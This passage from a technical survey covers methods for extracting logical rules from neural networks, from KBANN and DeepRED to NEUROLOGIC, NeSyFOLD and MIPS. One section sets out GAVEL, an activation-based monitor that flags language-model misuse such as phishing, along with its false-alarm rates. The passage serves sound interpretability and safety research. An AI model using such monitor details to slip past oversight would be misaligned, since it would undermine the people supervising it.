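Towell and Shavlik studied this further using the MONKS problems, a pair of artificial tasks for which the correct rules are known. They damaged the correct rules in various ways, built networks from the damaged versions, and measured how many training examples each network and the MofN rules extracted from it needed to classify all 432 possible inputs correctly. With one exception, the rules needed fewer examples than the network. The networks had learned their training examples perfectly, but accidental correlations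 among small weights caused errors on other inputs.

For the second MONKS problem, 7 of the 15 damaged versions produced networks that could not learn even their training examples, and the extraction methods rarely recovered the correct rules from these networks. In this problem, the answer is "yes" when exactly two of six conditions are true. Writing this rule in DNF takes 15 ANDs of six conditions each. Towell and Shavlik write it as "at least two, and not at least three". Wurm's definition of M-of-N rules also allows "exactly M", which reduces the rule to a single condition.

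Rules that are more accurate than their network cannot have perfect fidelity. If they are three percentage points more accurate, their fidelity is at most 97%.

The MofN rules disagree with the network most often on examples the network gets wrong. On training examples, their fidelity was 99% for promoters and 93% for splice junctions. On the examples that the network got wrong, they gave the same answer as the network only 10% and 31% of the time. The promoter task has just two classes, so the rules were right on about 90% of the network's errors there. Like the circuits that Li and colleagues fitted to BERT, these rules would do little to explain why the network makes mistakes. They also leave out the small weights that may have caused those mistakes.

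### When the assumptions fail

Towell and Shavlik examined their trained networks and found that both assumptions generally held, although they cite work by Sutton suggesting that units' meanings may not always be stable.

Even small departures from 0 and 1 can matter. Suppose unit Z's inputs are hidden units, with A and C at activations of 0.85 and the others at 0. Both count as "on", so the rule 2-of-{A, C, F} is satisfied. But their weighted total is only 2 × 0.85 × 6.1 ≈ 10.4, which is below the bound of 10.9. A steeper sigmoid would push the activations closer to 1, but it would also change the network that the rules are meant to describe.

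Units are most likely to change their meaning when the experts' rules lack a concept that the task requires, because training then adapts existing units to represent it. A rule may still use the name "minus 35 region" after the unit has come to represent something else, which could mislead a reader more than no name would.

Rules are harder to extract from ordinary networks, which start from random weights. Their hidden units were never given names, and their weights may not fall into a few groups. Towell and Shavlik warn that such networks violate the method's assumptions, and in 1993 they still listed the need for a knowledge-based network as a limitation.

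Training can fix part of this problem. In *Learning Symbolic Rules Using Artificial Neural Networks*, Craven and Shavlik (1993) used soft weight-sharing, which draws a network's weights into loose clusters during training. NofM then worked on networks that had not been built from rules, and the rules it extracted did better on new examples than those from C4.5. In *Template-Based Algorithms for Connectionist Rule Extraction*, Alexander and Mozer instead matched the weights to templates, each describing the range of weights that corresponds to a certain logical expression. Clustering the weights shortens a unit's rule but doesn't show what the unit's inputs represent.

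### Shorter rules for other threshold units

Some units have short rules even though their weights do not form groups. Liu, Melkman and Akutsu (2020), in *Extracting Boolean and Probabilistic Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, find many of them with a few simple tests. After rewriting negative weights as NOTs, their algorithm takes the input with the largest weight:

- If this weight alone reaches the bound, the rule is "this input OR (a rule for the rest)".
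- If the other weights together cannot reach the bound, the rule is "this input AND (a rule for the rest, with the bound lowered by this weight)".
- If neither is true, the algorithm checks for an M-of-N rule. One exists if the M smallest weights reach the bound together but the M − 1 largest do not.
- If that also fails, the algorithm writes one rule for when the input is true and another for when it is false.

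Suppose a unit has weights of 0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and a bound of 1. Without the first input, the others add up to only 0.8, so the first is necessary, and the bound for the rest drops to 0.5. Without the second input, the remaining four add up to only 0.4, so the second is necessary too. The bound is now 0.1, which any remaining input can reach. The rule is x1 AND x2 AND (x3 OR x4 OR x5 OR x6). An older algorithm by Tsukimoto produces rules in disjunctive normal form (DNF), so it gives four conjunctions joined by OR for the same unit. The difference is larger for a unit that is active when at least two of five inputs are on, where it gives ten conjunctions.

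The new algorithm can still miss a short rule. For example, a unit with weights of 12, 11, 11, 10, 10, 10 and 1 and a bound of 29 fires when at least three of its first six inputs are true. The seventh input never matters, but its small weight makes the M-of-N test fail, so the algorithm returns a long nested expression. Removing irrelevant inputs first, as in step 3 of MofN, would solve this case. But in the worst case, the algorithm's output grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

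Hidden layers make the problem worse, because each unit's rule has to include the rules of the units that feed into it. Liu and colleagues therefore allowed at most three conditions per AND, which makes the rules approximate. They trained networks of three designs to predict the party of members of the US Congress from their votes, and to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones. The extracted rules were 98.3% and 99.7% accurate. These figures measure accuracy on the training data, not fidelity.

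For each task, all three designs gave the same rule. The mushroom rule classifies a mushroom as edible if it has no odor or smells of almond or anise, unless its spore print is green. C4.5, which doesn't use a network, found the same rule without the exception for green spores, so the rule may reveal more about mushrooms than about how any of the networks classified them. When Liu and colleagues trained one network much longer, until its training error was very low, they instead got a rule with more than 20 conditions, even though they limited each AND to three.

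They also offer probabilistic rules for cases where an exact rule would be too long. For example, if a unit has weights of 3, 2, 2 and 1 and a bound of 4, and each input is true half the time, independently of the others, then the unit fires with probability 7/8 when the first input is true and 1/4 when it is false. These probabilities are easy to understand and exact under that assumption, but real inputs are rarely independent.

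An exact rule can be written as a decision diagram instead of a list of ANDs. Shi and colleagues turn each unit into such a diagram, which tests one input at a time and branches on the answer. Unlike in a tree, branches can merge again. For a 10-of-20 rule, branches that have tested the same inputs can merge if they found the same number true, so a diagram with 110 tests can replace the 184,756 ANDs. If a unit has n inputs and whole-number weights, the size of its diagram grows at most in proportion to n × W, where W is the sum of the absolute values of the weights and the bound. The problem is NP-hard in general, so there is probably no efficient algorithm for every case, but rounding the weights to a fixed precision lets the method handle networks with hundreds of inputs.

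To cover a whole network, Shi and colleagues connected the units' diagrams into a circuit and converted it into a form that a computer can analyze efficiently. They used this to calculate how many inputs would have to change before a network changed its answer. Two networks trained on the same handwritten digits both had very high accuracy, but one changed its answer after far fewer input changes than the other. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) also uses decision diagrams to check networks whose units take and return only −1 and 1. Large diagrams are hard for people to read, so they are better suited to checking networks than to explaining them. Both approaches require units that are strictly on or off, which excludes ReLU networks, where the size of an activation affects the next layer.

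## How are rules learned from recorded activations?

Rules read off the weights are exact only for units that are strictly on or off. Other methods avoid this restriction by learning rules from examples of the network's behavior. They usually have three steps:

1. Run the network on many inputs and record its hidden activations and outputs.
2. Write the results as a table with one row per input, one column per binary symbol, and a final column for the answer.
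3. Run a rule learner, such as a decision-tree program, to find a short set of rules that predicts the answer from the symbols.

A decision-tree program can choose the thresholds itself, in which case steps 2 and 3 happen together.

The final column of the table can hold the network's output, in which case the rule learner optimizes fidelity to the network, or the correct answer, in which case it optimizes accuracy and the network only supplies the symbols. Either way, the rules depend on the inputs in the table and may fail on others.

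### Working backwards from the output

*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extends CRED, an older method for networks with one hidden layer, to networks with any number of hidden layers. It starts by fitting the network's output, rather than the correct answer, and works back to the input. At each layer, it uses C4.5 to build decision trees that predict that layer's symbols from the activations one layer closer to the input.

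González and colleagues illustrate the method with a small network that computes A OR B. One of its three hidden units has the same activation for every input, so the trees ignore it. The other two, here called u and v, have these activations:

| A | B | u | v | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | yes |

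The first tree predicts the output from the hidden units and gives the rule IF v is not above 0 OR u is above 0 THEN "yes". DeepRED then builds a tree for each of these two conditions, predicting it from the inputs. According to these trees, v is not above 0 when A is false and B is true, and u is above 0 when A is true. Substituting these into the first rule gives IF (NOT A AND B) OR A THEN "yes", which simplifies to A OR B. Each additional hidden layer requires another round of trees and substitutions.

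### Why the rules multiply

Substitution can produce very large rule sets. Suppose a rule has three conditions, and the tree for each condition gives four alternative rules with two conditions each. Any combination of one alternative per condition makes the original rule true, so one rule becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules with six conditions each. If the same happens one layer further back, each of the 64 rules becomes 4⁶ = 4,096 rules, for a total of 262,144.

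DeepRED deletes redundant conditions and rules that can never hold, such as one that requires an input to be both below 0.1 and above 0.2. Even so, 46% of Zilke and colleagues' runs on five small networks exceeded the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Only 4 of 21 runs finished for a network that distinguished handwritten 1s from other digits, and DeepRED could not process this network until a program removed the less important inputs.

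Errors also accumulate, because each tree only approximates the condition it replaces. If each tree is right on 95% of inputs and the errors are independent, a rule with six conditions has all of them right on only about 74% of inputs. González and colleagues added a step that prunes the rules between substitutions, partly to limit these errors.

### A case where hidden layers help

In one test, Zilke and colleagues used the parity function, which returns "yes" when an odd number of inputs are 1. Parity is very hard for decision trees because no single input provides any information about the answer. The researchers built a network by hand that computes parity for eight inputs in steps, each combining a few values.

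In the four-input version, this structure lets DeepRED learn each step completely from just four of the 16 possible inputs, for example 0011, 1101, 1000 and 0110. These four contain every combination of the first two digits, of the last two digits, and of the two pairs' results.

DeepRED reproduced the eight-input parity network perfectly when given 150 of the 256 possible inputs. C4.5, fitted directly to the network's inputs and outputs, never did better than chance. DeepRED's rules were still hard to read, because parity in disjunctive normal form (an OR of ANDs) requires 128 ANDs of eight conditions each.

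However, González and colleagues could not repeat this success with networks that had the same layer sizes but learned parity through ordinary training. The extracted rules were right on at most half of the unseen inputs. Most of the logic was between the inputs and the first hidden layer, where the rules overfit.

Experiments on 20 logical functions gave a similar result. Rules from ordinary trained networks were not significantly better than C4.5 on unseen inputs. After retraining removed many of the connections, the rules beat C4.5 on 16 of the 20 functions when a quarter of the inputs were available for learning. The hidden layers were therefore useful mainly in networks built or retrained to have a simple structure.

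### Replacing whole rules

ECLAIRE (Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2021) avoids most of the multiplication of rules. It uses C5.0, the successor to C4.5, to find rules that predict the network's output from the activations of each hidden layer separately. It then treats each rule's whole condition as one true-or-false statement and finds rules that predict this statement from the inputs. If the three-condition rule described earlier needs four input rules, it becomes 4 rules instead of 64.

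ECLAIRE also links each hidden layer directly to the inputs, so the number of rules adds up across layers instead of multiplying. When ECLAIRE uses C5.0, its running time grows at most in proportion to d × N³ × m, where d is the number of hidden layers, N is the number of inputs in the table, and m is the largest number of units in a layer. DeepRED's running time grows exponentially.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared ECLAIRE with a version of DeepRED that also used C5.0, and with C5.0 fitted directly to the network's inputs and outputs. Their XOR task has ten inputs between 0 and 1, with the answer "yes" when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. MAGIC and MiniBooNE are two-class particle-physics tasks, and Letters has 26 classes. The table shows fidelity, with the average number of rules in brackets.

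| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | C5.0 without hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | 88.1% (9,150) | 91.4% (87) | 53.0% (1) |
| MAGIC | 81.0% (5,143) | 87.4% (396) | 85.4% (58) |
| MiniBooNE | 86.4% (263) | 94.6% (1,485) | 94.1% (151) |
| Letters | 4.1% (16,203) | 55.7% (1,219) | 60.3% (468) |

On Letters, DeepRED did about as well as random guessing. It could finish within six hours only with settings that kept its trees small. Its rule counts also varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 16,000 across five splits of the XOR data. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to the substitution, since small changes in the data can change a tree substantially, and DeepRED then multiplies the differences.

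ECLAIRE had higher fidelity than DeepRED on all four tasks, but its advantage over C5.0 was usually small. On MiniBooNE it beat C5.0 by half a percentage point with about ten times as many rules, and on Letters its fidelity was lower than C5.0's. Its fidelity on Letters rose to 64.7% when Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues included the inputs as an extra layer.

ECLAIRE's final rules also don't show how activations in one layer lead to activations in the next. Rules from the first hidden layer and rules from the last are all in the same list and vote on the answer.

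### Do the hidden layers add anything?

*CGXPLAIN* (Hemker, Shams and Jamnik, 2023) first finds rules that predict the network's output from the inputs alone. For each hidden layer, it then looks for rules that predict, from the layer's activations, where the first rules disagree with the network. It rewrites these new rules in terms of the inputs and keeps only the ones that increase fidelity.

CGXPLAIN also replaces decision trees with column generation, an optimization method that searches for accurate rules while penalizing the number of rules and conditions. On XOR, it reached 92.4% fidelity with an average of only 3.6 rules, none of which came from the hidden layers. C5.0 therefore failed on XOR because of how it builds trees, not because it lacked access to the hidden layers.

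Using the hidden layers raised fidelity slightly on harder tasks, from 90.4% to 91.5% on MAGIC and from 91.1% to 92.4% on a task about whether homeowners repay their credit. Hemker and colleagues found that the improvement tended to be larger where the network was less accurate.

This makes it hard to justify decompositional methods on fidelity alone. A better reason to use them is to learn about the hidden units, but ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN remove hidden units from their final rules.

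### Changing the network first

*A DEXiRE for Extracting Propositional Rules from Neural Networks via Binarization* (Contreras, Marini and colleagues, 2022) simplifies the network before extracting rules from it. DEXiRE copies the network, replaces the copy's hidden layers with layers whose activations are −1 or 1, and trains the copy further. It then identifies the units that are most often on for each class and joins them into a logical rule for each layer. Finally, it learns rules from the inputs to the first hidden layer and substitutes the rule sets into each other.

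The resulting patterns can be very simple. In a network with four hidden layers that classified iris flowers, the pattern for one species was one unit in each hidden layer, all on, and the pattern for another was the same four units, all off.

Contreras and colleagues compared DEXiRE with ECLAIRE on several tasks, including these three with two classes. Length is the average number of conditions in the whole rule set.

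| Task | DEXiRE fidelity | DEXiRE length | ECLAIRE fidelity | ECLAIRE length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 90% | 4.8 | 93% | 6.4 |
| Banknotes | 95% | 13.8 | 95% | 13.8 |
| Diabetes | 90% | 8.4 | 86% | 11.8 |

DEXiRE's rules were shorter on two tasks, with higher fidelity on one and lower fidelity on the other. The fidelity scores compare the rules with the original network, but the binary symbols come from the retrained copy. Even if the copy gives the same outputs, a unit that is on for one class in the copy may behave differently in the original. DEXiRE also groups the recorded patterns "by class", but the published description doesn't specify whether this means the correct class or the network's output.

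### NEUROLOGIC: rules for one layer

NEUROLOGIC, by Geng and colleagues, extracts rules from any single layer the user chooses, without substituting rules from one layer into another. It chooses thresholds and symbols by purity, then records which of a class's symbols are true for each input in the class.

Their example has four symbols, p1 to p4, and five inputs. The patterns are 1111, 1110, 1110, 1101 and 1101, where 1 means true. Only three of these are different, and each becomes an AND:

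The input belongs to the class if p1 and p2 are both true and at least one of p3 and p4 is true.

This is equivalent to p1 AND p2 AND (p3 OR p4). It covers all five inputs, but it does little more than list patterns that have already occurred. A new member of the class with the pattern 1011 would not match. With the 15 symbols per class that Geng and colleagues use for a language model, there are 32,768 possible patterns, so many new inputs could fail to match. The rule can also be true for inputs from other classes, because it was built only from members of the class.

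Geng and colleagues therefore use a decision tree to find a shorter rule that separates the class from the others. For example, if p1 and p2 are never both true outside the class, the tree needs only IF p1 AND p2. This rule also covers the pattern 1100, which did not occur in the five inputs. The paper defines purity and the rules using inputs from a class and their labels, which suggests that the method fits the correct answers and not the network's outputs.

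Geng and colleagues report these results for XOR and MAGIC. The last column is the average number of conditions per rule. For ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN, it comes from dividing the total number of conditions by the number of rules.

| Task | Method | Accuracy | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR | ECLAIRE | 91.8% | 91.4% | 87.0 | 3.0 |
| XOR | CGXPLAIN | 96.7% | 92.4% | 3.6 | 2.9 |
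| XOR | NEUROLOGIC | 89.6% | 90.3% | 10.8 | 6.8 |
| MAGIC | ECLAIRE | 84.6% | 87.4% | 392.2 | 3.9 |
| MAGIC | CGXPLAIN | 84.4% | 91.5% | 7.4 | 1.6 |
| MAGIC | NEUROLOGIC | 84.6% | 90.8% | 6.0 | 3.6 |

Geng and colleagues mistakenly conclude that NEUROLOGIC consistently produces the most concise rules. Their column for average rule length gives the average for NEUROLOGIC but the total for ECLAIRE and CGXPLAIN. Hemker and colleagues published the same figures as total terms. With the correction, CGXPLAIN has shorter rules than NEUROLOGIC on both tasks, and fewer conditions overall. NEUROLOGIC's advantage is speed. On MAGIC it took 17 seconds, compared with 45 for CGXPLAIN and 240 for ECLAIRE.

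### Rules for a language model

Because NEUROLOGIC needs only one layer, it can also handle larger networks. Geng and colleagues used it on the DistilBERT model, with about 66 million parameters, that sorts tweets by emotion. The table gives the results for each layer, with rule counts summed over the four emotions (anger, joy, optimism and sadness).

| Layer | Accuracy of the rules | Number of rules |
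|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.92% | 240 |
| 2 | 43.70% | 226 |
| 3 | 62.84% | 280 |
| 4 | 66.92% | 245 |
| 5 | 78.89% | 149 |
| 6 | 80.58% | 114 |

DistilBERT's own accuracy is 80.59%, so the rules from layer 6 are practically as accurate as the model. They are also short, with about five conditions each. Five symbols per class were often enough, and adding more could reduce accuracy in the first two layers because the extra symbols were noisier.

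These 114 rules do much the same job as the small classifier that turns DistilBERT's last-layer activations into an answer. They do not show how the model produced those activations, so they do not explain how it recognizes emotions.

The rules from earlier layers do not fill this gap, because each set predicts the emotion directly from one layer, and no rule connects a symbol in layer 3 to a symbol in layer 6. Everything the later layers use has to pass through layer 1, so the low accuracy of the layer 1 rules does not show that the necessary information is missing there. The information may be spread over many units, so that thresholds on a few of them miss it.

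The fidelity of the layer 6 rules could also be much lower than their accuracy. If the rules and the model made their mistakes on entirely different tweets, they would agree on only 61% of them.

Geng and colleagues also tried to connect the rules to words. They took the highest-scoring rule for sadness in each layer and hid words in the tweets to see which hidden words made the rule stop holding. In the first two layers, these were mostly common words, such as "the", "I" and "of". In the last two, they were mostly words such as "sad", "lost" and "depression".

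They then compared the top words with those from EmoLex, a dictionary that links words to emotions. For sadness, NEUROLOGIC's words had an F1 score of 0.499, compared with 0.297 for EmoLex. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method finds most of the sad tweets and wrongly flags few others. NEUROLOGIC's words are a better guide to sadness than the dictionary, but they still miss many sad tweets, wrongly flag many others, or both. A list of words also cannot show how the model handles a phrase like "not sad".

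### Rules with exceptions for images

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) applies the same method to convolutional neural networks that classify images. Each kernel, or filter, in such a network responds to a certain visual pattern. NeSyFOLD makes a table with one row per image and one column per kernel in the last convolutional layer. It then learns rules from this table to replace all the layers after that one, so the original network still does most of the image processing.

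NeSyFOLD counts a kernel as "on" if the norm of its activations exceeds 0.6 times the mean plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. This threshold can be lower than the mean. For example, a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 4 give a threshold of 8.8.

The rule learner, FOLD-SE-M, writes rules that hold by default but have exceptions, for example "an animal flies if it is a bird, unless it is a penguin." It first adds conditions that include many images from a class and few from outside it. If the rule still includes too many wrong images, FOLD-SE-M swaps the roles of the two groups and learns a rule for the exceptions, which can have exceptions of their own. The user sets the maximum ratio of wrong to correct images in the default part and the minimum number of images a rule must cover.

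In one example from Padalkar and colleagues, a rule puts an image in class 2 if kernel 54 is on and kernel 3 is off, unless an exception applies. After an algorithm names the kernels, the rule classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains a bathtub and no bed, with the same exception.

Exceptions can make rules much shorter. Suppose a class applies by default when a is true, except when b1 and b2 are both true, or c1 and c2 are, or d1 and d2 are. In DNF, this takes eight conjunctions, because each must include a and negate one symbol from each pair. However, to know whether a rule applies, a reader has to keep track of its exceptions and any exceptions to those.

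Padalkar and colleagues tested NeSyFOLD on photographs of places and on 43 kinds of traffic signs. The original networks were 97% accurate with two kinds of places, 70% with ten, and 98% on the traffic signs. The rules' accuracy and fidelity generally fell as the number of classes grew. The researchers think this is because representing more classes takes more kernels, so turning the kernels into binary symbols loses more information.

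NeSyFOLD had higher accuracy and fidelity than ERIC, the earlier method for image networks, and produced much smaller rule sets. ERIC's code is proprietary, so Padalkar and colleagues compared NeSyFOLD with ERIC's published results, and the two methods did not explain the same trained networks. For the ten kinds of places, they learned the rules only from the 10% of images in each class on which the network was most confident. We may therefore learn little from these rules about how the network handles difficult images. In describing the method, Padalkar and colleagues do not specify whether they trained the rules to predict the correct classes or the network's outputs.

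Padalkar and colleagues reduced the rule sets further by retraining the networks with Elite BackProp, which makes each class depend on a few strongly active kernels. They report that this did not compromise accuracy or fidelity. *Using Logic Programming and Kernel Grouping for Improving Interpretability* (2024) introduces *NeSyFOLD-G*, which instead groups kernels that respond similarly to images before turning them into binary symbols.

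*Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters* (Padalkar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains the kernels to be nearly on or off from the start. Compared with earlier methods, this improved accuracy by 9% and made the rule sets 53% smaller on average. The accuracy gap between the rules and the original network narrowed to 3%. As with Elite BackProp, the rules describe a network whose training made it easier to explain, and may not apply to one trained in the ordinary way.

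Vision transformers, which many newer image systems use, lack the convolutional kernels that NeSyFOLD relies on. Sawant and Krejčí describe an extension, NeSyViT, that adds a layer of sparse "concept" units to the transformer and passes their binary values to FOLD-SE-M. The resulting rules refer to these added units, so they explain the rest of the transformer only as far as the units reflect it.

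## What changes when people design the rules instead of searching for them?

Extracting rules involves choosing which binary symbols to use, what form the rules take, and which rule of that form to adopt. People can make each choice themselves or have a program search for the best option. For example, experts wrote KBANN's starting rules by hand, while NEUROLOGIC searches recorded activations for symbols and rules that identify a class.

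Three other methods differ in how much they leave to search. In *GAVEL* (Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026), people make all three choices. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) fixes the form of the rules and searches for the rest. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) searches for almost everything, but people still choose which operations a formula may contain.

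| Method | Binary symbols | Form of the rule | Particular rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rozenfeld and colleagues | Designed: detectors for named elements, such as "threaten" | Designed: AND, OR and NOT | Designed: people write it |
| Friedman and colleagues | Searched: SAE features | Designed: three patterns of attention | Searched: pairs of features with high scores |
| Michaud and colleagues | Searched: clusters of hidden states | Mostly searched: any formula built from a fixed list of operations | Searched: the shortest formula that fits |

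### Writing rules over named elements

GAVEL monitors a language model's activations while the model writes and raises an alarm when a rule holds. Its symbols are "cognitive elements", Rozenfeld and colleagues' term for things a model might be doing or discussing. They defined 23, including directives to the user ("click"), tasks ("create content"), behaviors ("threaten") and topics ("taxation").

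To build a detector for these elements, they used GPT-4.1 to generate short texts illustrating each one, such as threatening sentences for "threaten". They then instructed the monitored model to think about the element while revising each text, and recorded the outputs of its attention layers for the tokens it wrote. These recordings were better training data than recordings of the model processing the texts without that instruction. They trained a small recurrent network to turn the recordings into a probability for each element at each token, then applied a threshold to get a binary symbol.

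Each training text illustrates only one element, but real conversations can involve several at once. The detector seems able to recognize several elements together, since 54% of the misuse conversations that GAVEL detected had tokens where two or more elements passed their thresholds.

A scam can unfold over many messages, so the rules apply to a presence vector instead of to single tokens. This vector has one entry for each element c, which the program updates at every token t:

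s_t[c] = 1 if the detector found c at any of the last N tokens, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the detector finds "create content" only at token 40 and "click" only at token 300. If N is 100, the two entries are never 1 at the same time. If N covers the whole conversation, as it usually does in Rozenfeld and colleagues' experiments, both are 1 from token 300 onwards.

The rule for phishing (tricking people into giving up information or clicking harmful links) is:

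IF create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) THEN raise an alarm.

Here "provide" means telling someone to hand over information. The long window makes this rule rather broad. If a model drafts a newsletter and, an hour later, tells the user to click a button in the settings menu, the rule matches even though nothing harmful has happened.

Hand-written rules can also contain mistakes. Rozenfeld and colleagues print a readable version of this rule that has "grant" where their formula has "provide", and these are separate elements in their vocabulary. An auditor who checked only the readable version would be checking a different rule from the one in the formula.

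Unlike most of the rules discussed so far, this one states what people want to detect, not how the model computes its output. Rozenfeld and colleagues used the same rules for Mistral-7B and for models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, retraining only the detector. The rules don't depend on how any of these models works, so they should be judged by how much misuse they catch and how many false alarms they raise, rather than by fidelity.

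### How often the rules are right

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested GAVEL on nine kinds of misuse, including phishing, racist content and romance scams. For each kind, they used GPT-4.1 to generate 150 conversations with misuse and 500 harmless conversations on related topics. They used 50 of the misuse conversations of each kind to set the thresholds. The harmless conversations for racism included questions about the history and culture of ethnic groups.

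On Mistral-7B, GAVEL's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on misuse and on harmless conversations) was 96% across the nine kinds of misuse. It raised false alarms on at most 2% of the harmless conversations for any kind.

In the same paper's test of which activations to record, the chosen version of GAVEL caught between 89% and 100% of each kind of misuse. But it raised false alarms on 14% of the harmless conversations about online shopping and 9% of those related to racism, compared with 0% for both in the main results.

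The false-alarm rate on everyday conversations also varied between public datasets, from 0.8% on DialogueSum to 8.8% on UltraChat. An 8.8% rate would be a serious problem in practice. If one conversation in 1,000 involves misuse, GAVEL would raise about 88 false alarms for every real case, compared with about eight at the 0.8% rate.

### Describing attention with two scores

Friedman and colleagues try to describe the model itself. They studied GPT-2 small, a language model with 144 attention heads, the parts that move information between tokens. For each token, a head takes a weighted average of information from that token and the ones before it, using positive weights that add up to 1.

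The goal is a rule that predicts when a given SAE feature of a head's output is active. Friedman and colleagues also use SAE features to describe the head's input. At position i, the input is a list of numbers, x_i, which an SAE approximates as a sum over features:

x_i ≈ Σ_k f_k(i) · d_k

Here f_k(i) is the activation of feature k at position i, and d_k is the fixed list of numbers that this feature adds. The head multiplies each x_i by a matrix, W_V, and averages the results using attention weights a(t, i). If u is the direction that the output feature detects, its activation at token t is:

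ReLU(Σ_i a(t, i) · Σ_k f_k(i) · value-score(k)), where value-score(k) = d_kᵀ W_Vᵀ u

The value score measures how much input feature k raises the output feature when the head attends to a token with feature k. A negative score means feature k lowers the output feature.

The attention weights depend on the input features too. Two more matrices, W_Q and W_K, determine how strongly a feature q of the current token draws attention to a feature k of an earlier one:

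a(t, i) is proportional to exp(Σ_q Σ_k f_q(t) · f_k(i) · attn-score(q, k)), where attn-score(q, k) = d_qᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_k

Both scores come directly from the model's weights and the SAE features, so calculating them does not require running the model on any text. They lead to three forms of rule:

- **Skip-gram rules.** If both scores are positive, the output feature tends to be active when k appears earlier and q is the current token. One feature in the first layer follows the pattern "If … then", with a value score of 0.139 and an attention score of 0.132.
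- **Absence rules.** If k draws a lot of attention but has a negative value score, its presence suppresses the output feature.
- **Counting rules.** If some tokens raise the output feature and others lower it, the result can depend on how many there are of each.

The search then has to choose q and k from about 604 million possible pairs, because there are 24,576 input features. Friedman and colleagues keep the 100 features with the highest value scores and, for each, the 100 current-token features with the highest attention scores. They rank these 10,000 pairs either by the product of the two scores or by how strongly each pair affects the output feature on a small set of texts.

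The final description joins the best pairs with OR. It predicts that the output feature is active if, for at least one pair, the current token has q and either that token or an earlier one has k. This is a DNF rule with two conditions in each AND and every threshold set to zero.

### How well skip-gram rules fit

Friedman and colleagues tested 100 randomly chosen features from each head. For each feature, they took the 100 texts with the highest activations and 100 random texts where the activation was zero. (Their appendix gives 150 of each.) They used half of the texts to choose rules and the other half to test them. The rules had to predict only whether the feature was active.

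About 100 skip-gram rules were enough to describe most features well. But the fit was worse in later layers, where features also needed more rules. Friedman and colleagues suggest that this may be partly due to the SAE features. Later layers also depend on longer patterns, which a pair of tokens cannot capture.

The test was also fairly easy. It left out texts with moderate activations, and a random text is unlikely to resemble the ones that activate the feature. A rule that is too broad can therefore score well. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that their test favors finding active cases over avoiding false positives.

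For example, the best skip-gram rule for one first-layer feature is "://" followed later by "com", so the feature appears to detect the ends of web addresses. But the word "twitter" suppresses the feature. A more accurate description would be "web addresses, except those containing 'twitter'", but a test with few Twitter addresses would barely lower the simpler rule's score.

The published scores help explain the suppression. The token "://" has a value score of 0.119 and an attention score of 0.079, while "twitter" has a value score of −0.007 and an attention score of 0.097. To simplify, suppose that each relevant feature has an activation of 5 when its token is present, and that all other tokens have an attention total of 0 before the exponential.

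| Ten-token text ending in "com" | Attention to "://" | Attention to "twitter" | Output feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "://" only | 44% | – | 0.26 |
| With "://" and "twitter" | 27% | 43% | 0.15 |

Nearly all of the drop comes from "://" receiving less attention, since the value score for "twitter" is close to zero. A search only for features with strongly negative value scores would miss this exception.

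Such exceptions appear to be common. For most of the features, Friedman and colleagues found an input feature that drew more attention than the one in the best skip-gram rule and had a negative value score. Between 5% and 25% of the texts that matched a skip-gram rule also contained the interfering feature. For features in the first layer, they checked that the interfering feature caused the suppression by adding one to four copies of a suitable word to the start of texts. The activation fell as they added more copies.

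They also found a few counting rules, including one for a feature whose activation tends to rise as the word "games" appears more often. No list of skip-gram rules can express this, because each rule checks only whether a feature is present. The search could have found counting rules only if someone had first included them as a possible form.

The search for rules is also limited because it assumes that the same input feature both draws attention and raises the output feature. Suppose an output feature is active whenever the previous token is an adjective. The token draws attention because of its position, but it raises the output feature because it is an adjective. A search for one feature that scores high on both effects could miss the position feature and the adjective feature.

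### Searching for a whole program

Michaud and colleagues give the search much more freedom. Their method, MIPS, turns recurrent networks into short Python programs. A recurrent network takes in a sequence one item at a time and stores what it needs in a hidden state, h. At each step, it computes a new state from the old one and the next item, x, and then an output, y:

h_new = f(h_old, x) and y = g(h_new)

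MIPS has four steps:

1. **Train a small network.** It looks for the smallest network that gets every test answer right.
2. **Simplify the weights.** Many different sets of weights produce the same outputs, so it converts the network to one of the simplest.
3. **Replace the hidden states with bits or integers.** If the states form tight clusters, each cluster becomes a combination of bits. If they form a regular grid, each point becomes a set of whole numbers.
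4. **Search for formulas.** It lists what f and g do to these bits or integers, and looks for the shortest formulas that give the same results.

For integers, the program looks for a spacing that divides every gap between the states evenly. If a one-number state takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7, every gap is a multiple of 1.5. The program can then write the states as 0.2 plus 1.5 times 1, 2, 4 and 5, and replace the original values with those whole numbers.

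In a network that adds binary numbers, 10,000 recorded states formed four clusters, which correspond to two bits. The clusters are not labeled with the pairs of bits they stand for, so MIPS tries all 24 assignments and keeps the one that gives the shortest program. The number of assignments rises to 40,320 for three bits and about 21 trillion for four.

The resulting program adds numbers the way people do on paper. If c and d are the next digits and b is the carry, then:

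- the output digit is 1 if an odd number of b, c and d are 1;
- the new carry is 1 if b + c + d is more than 1.

The second formula is the M-of-N rule 2-of-{b, c, d}, which the search found without anyone specifying that form. Michaud and colleagues also proved that the program adds any two binary numbers correctly, including ones outside the test set.

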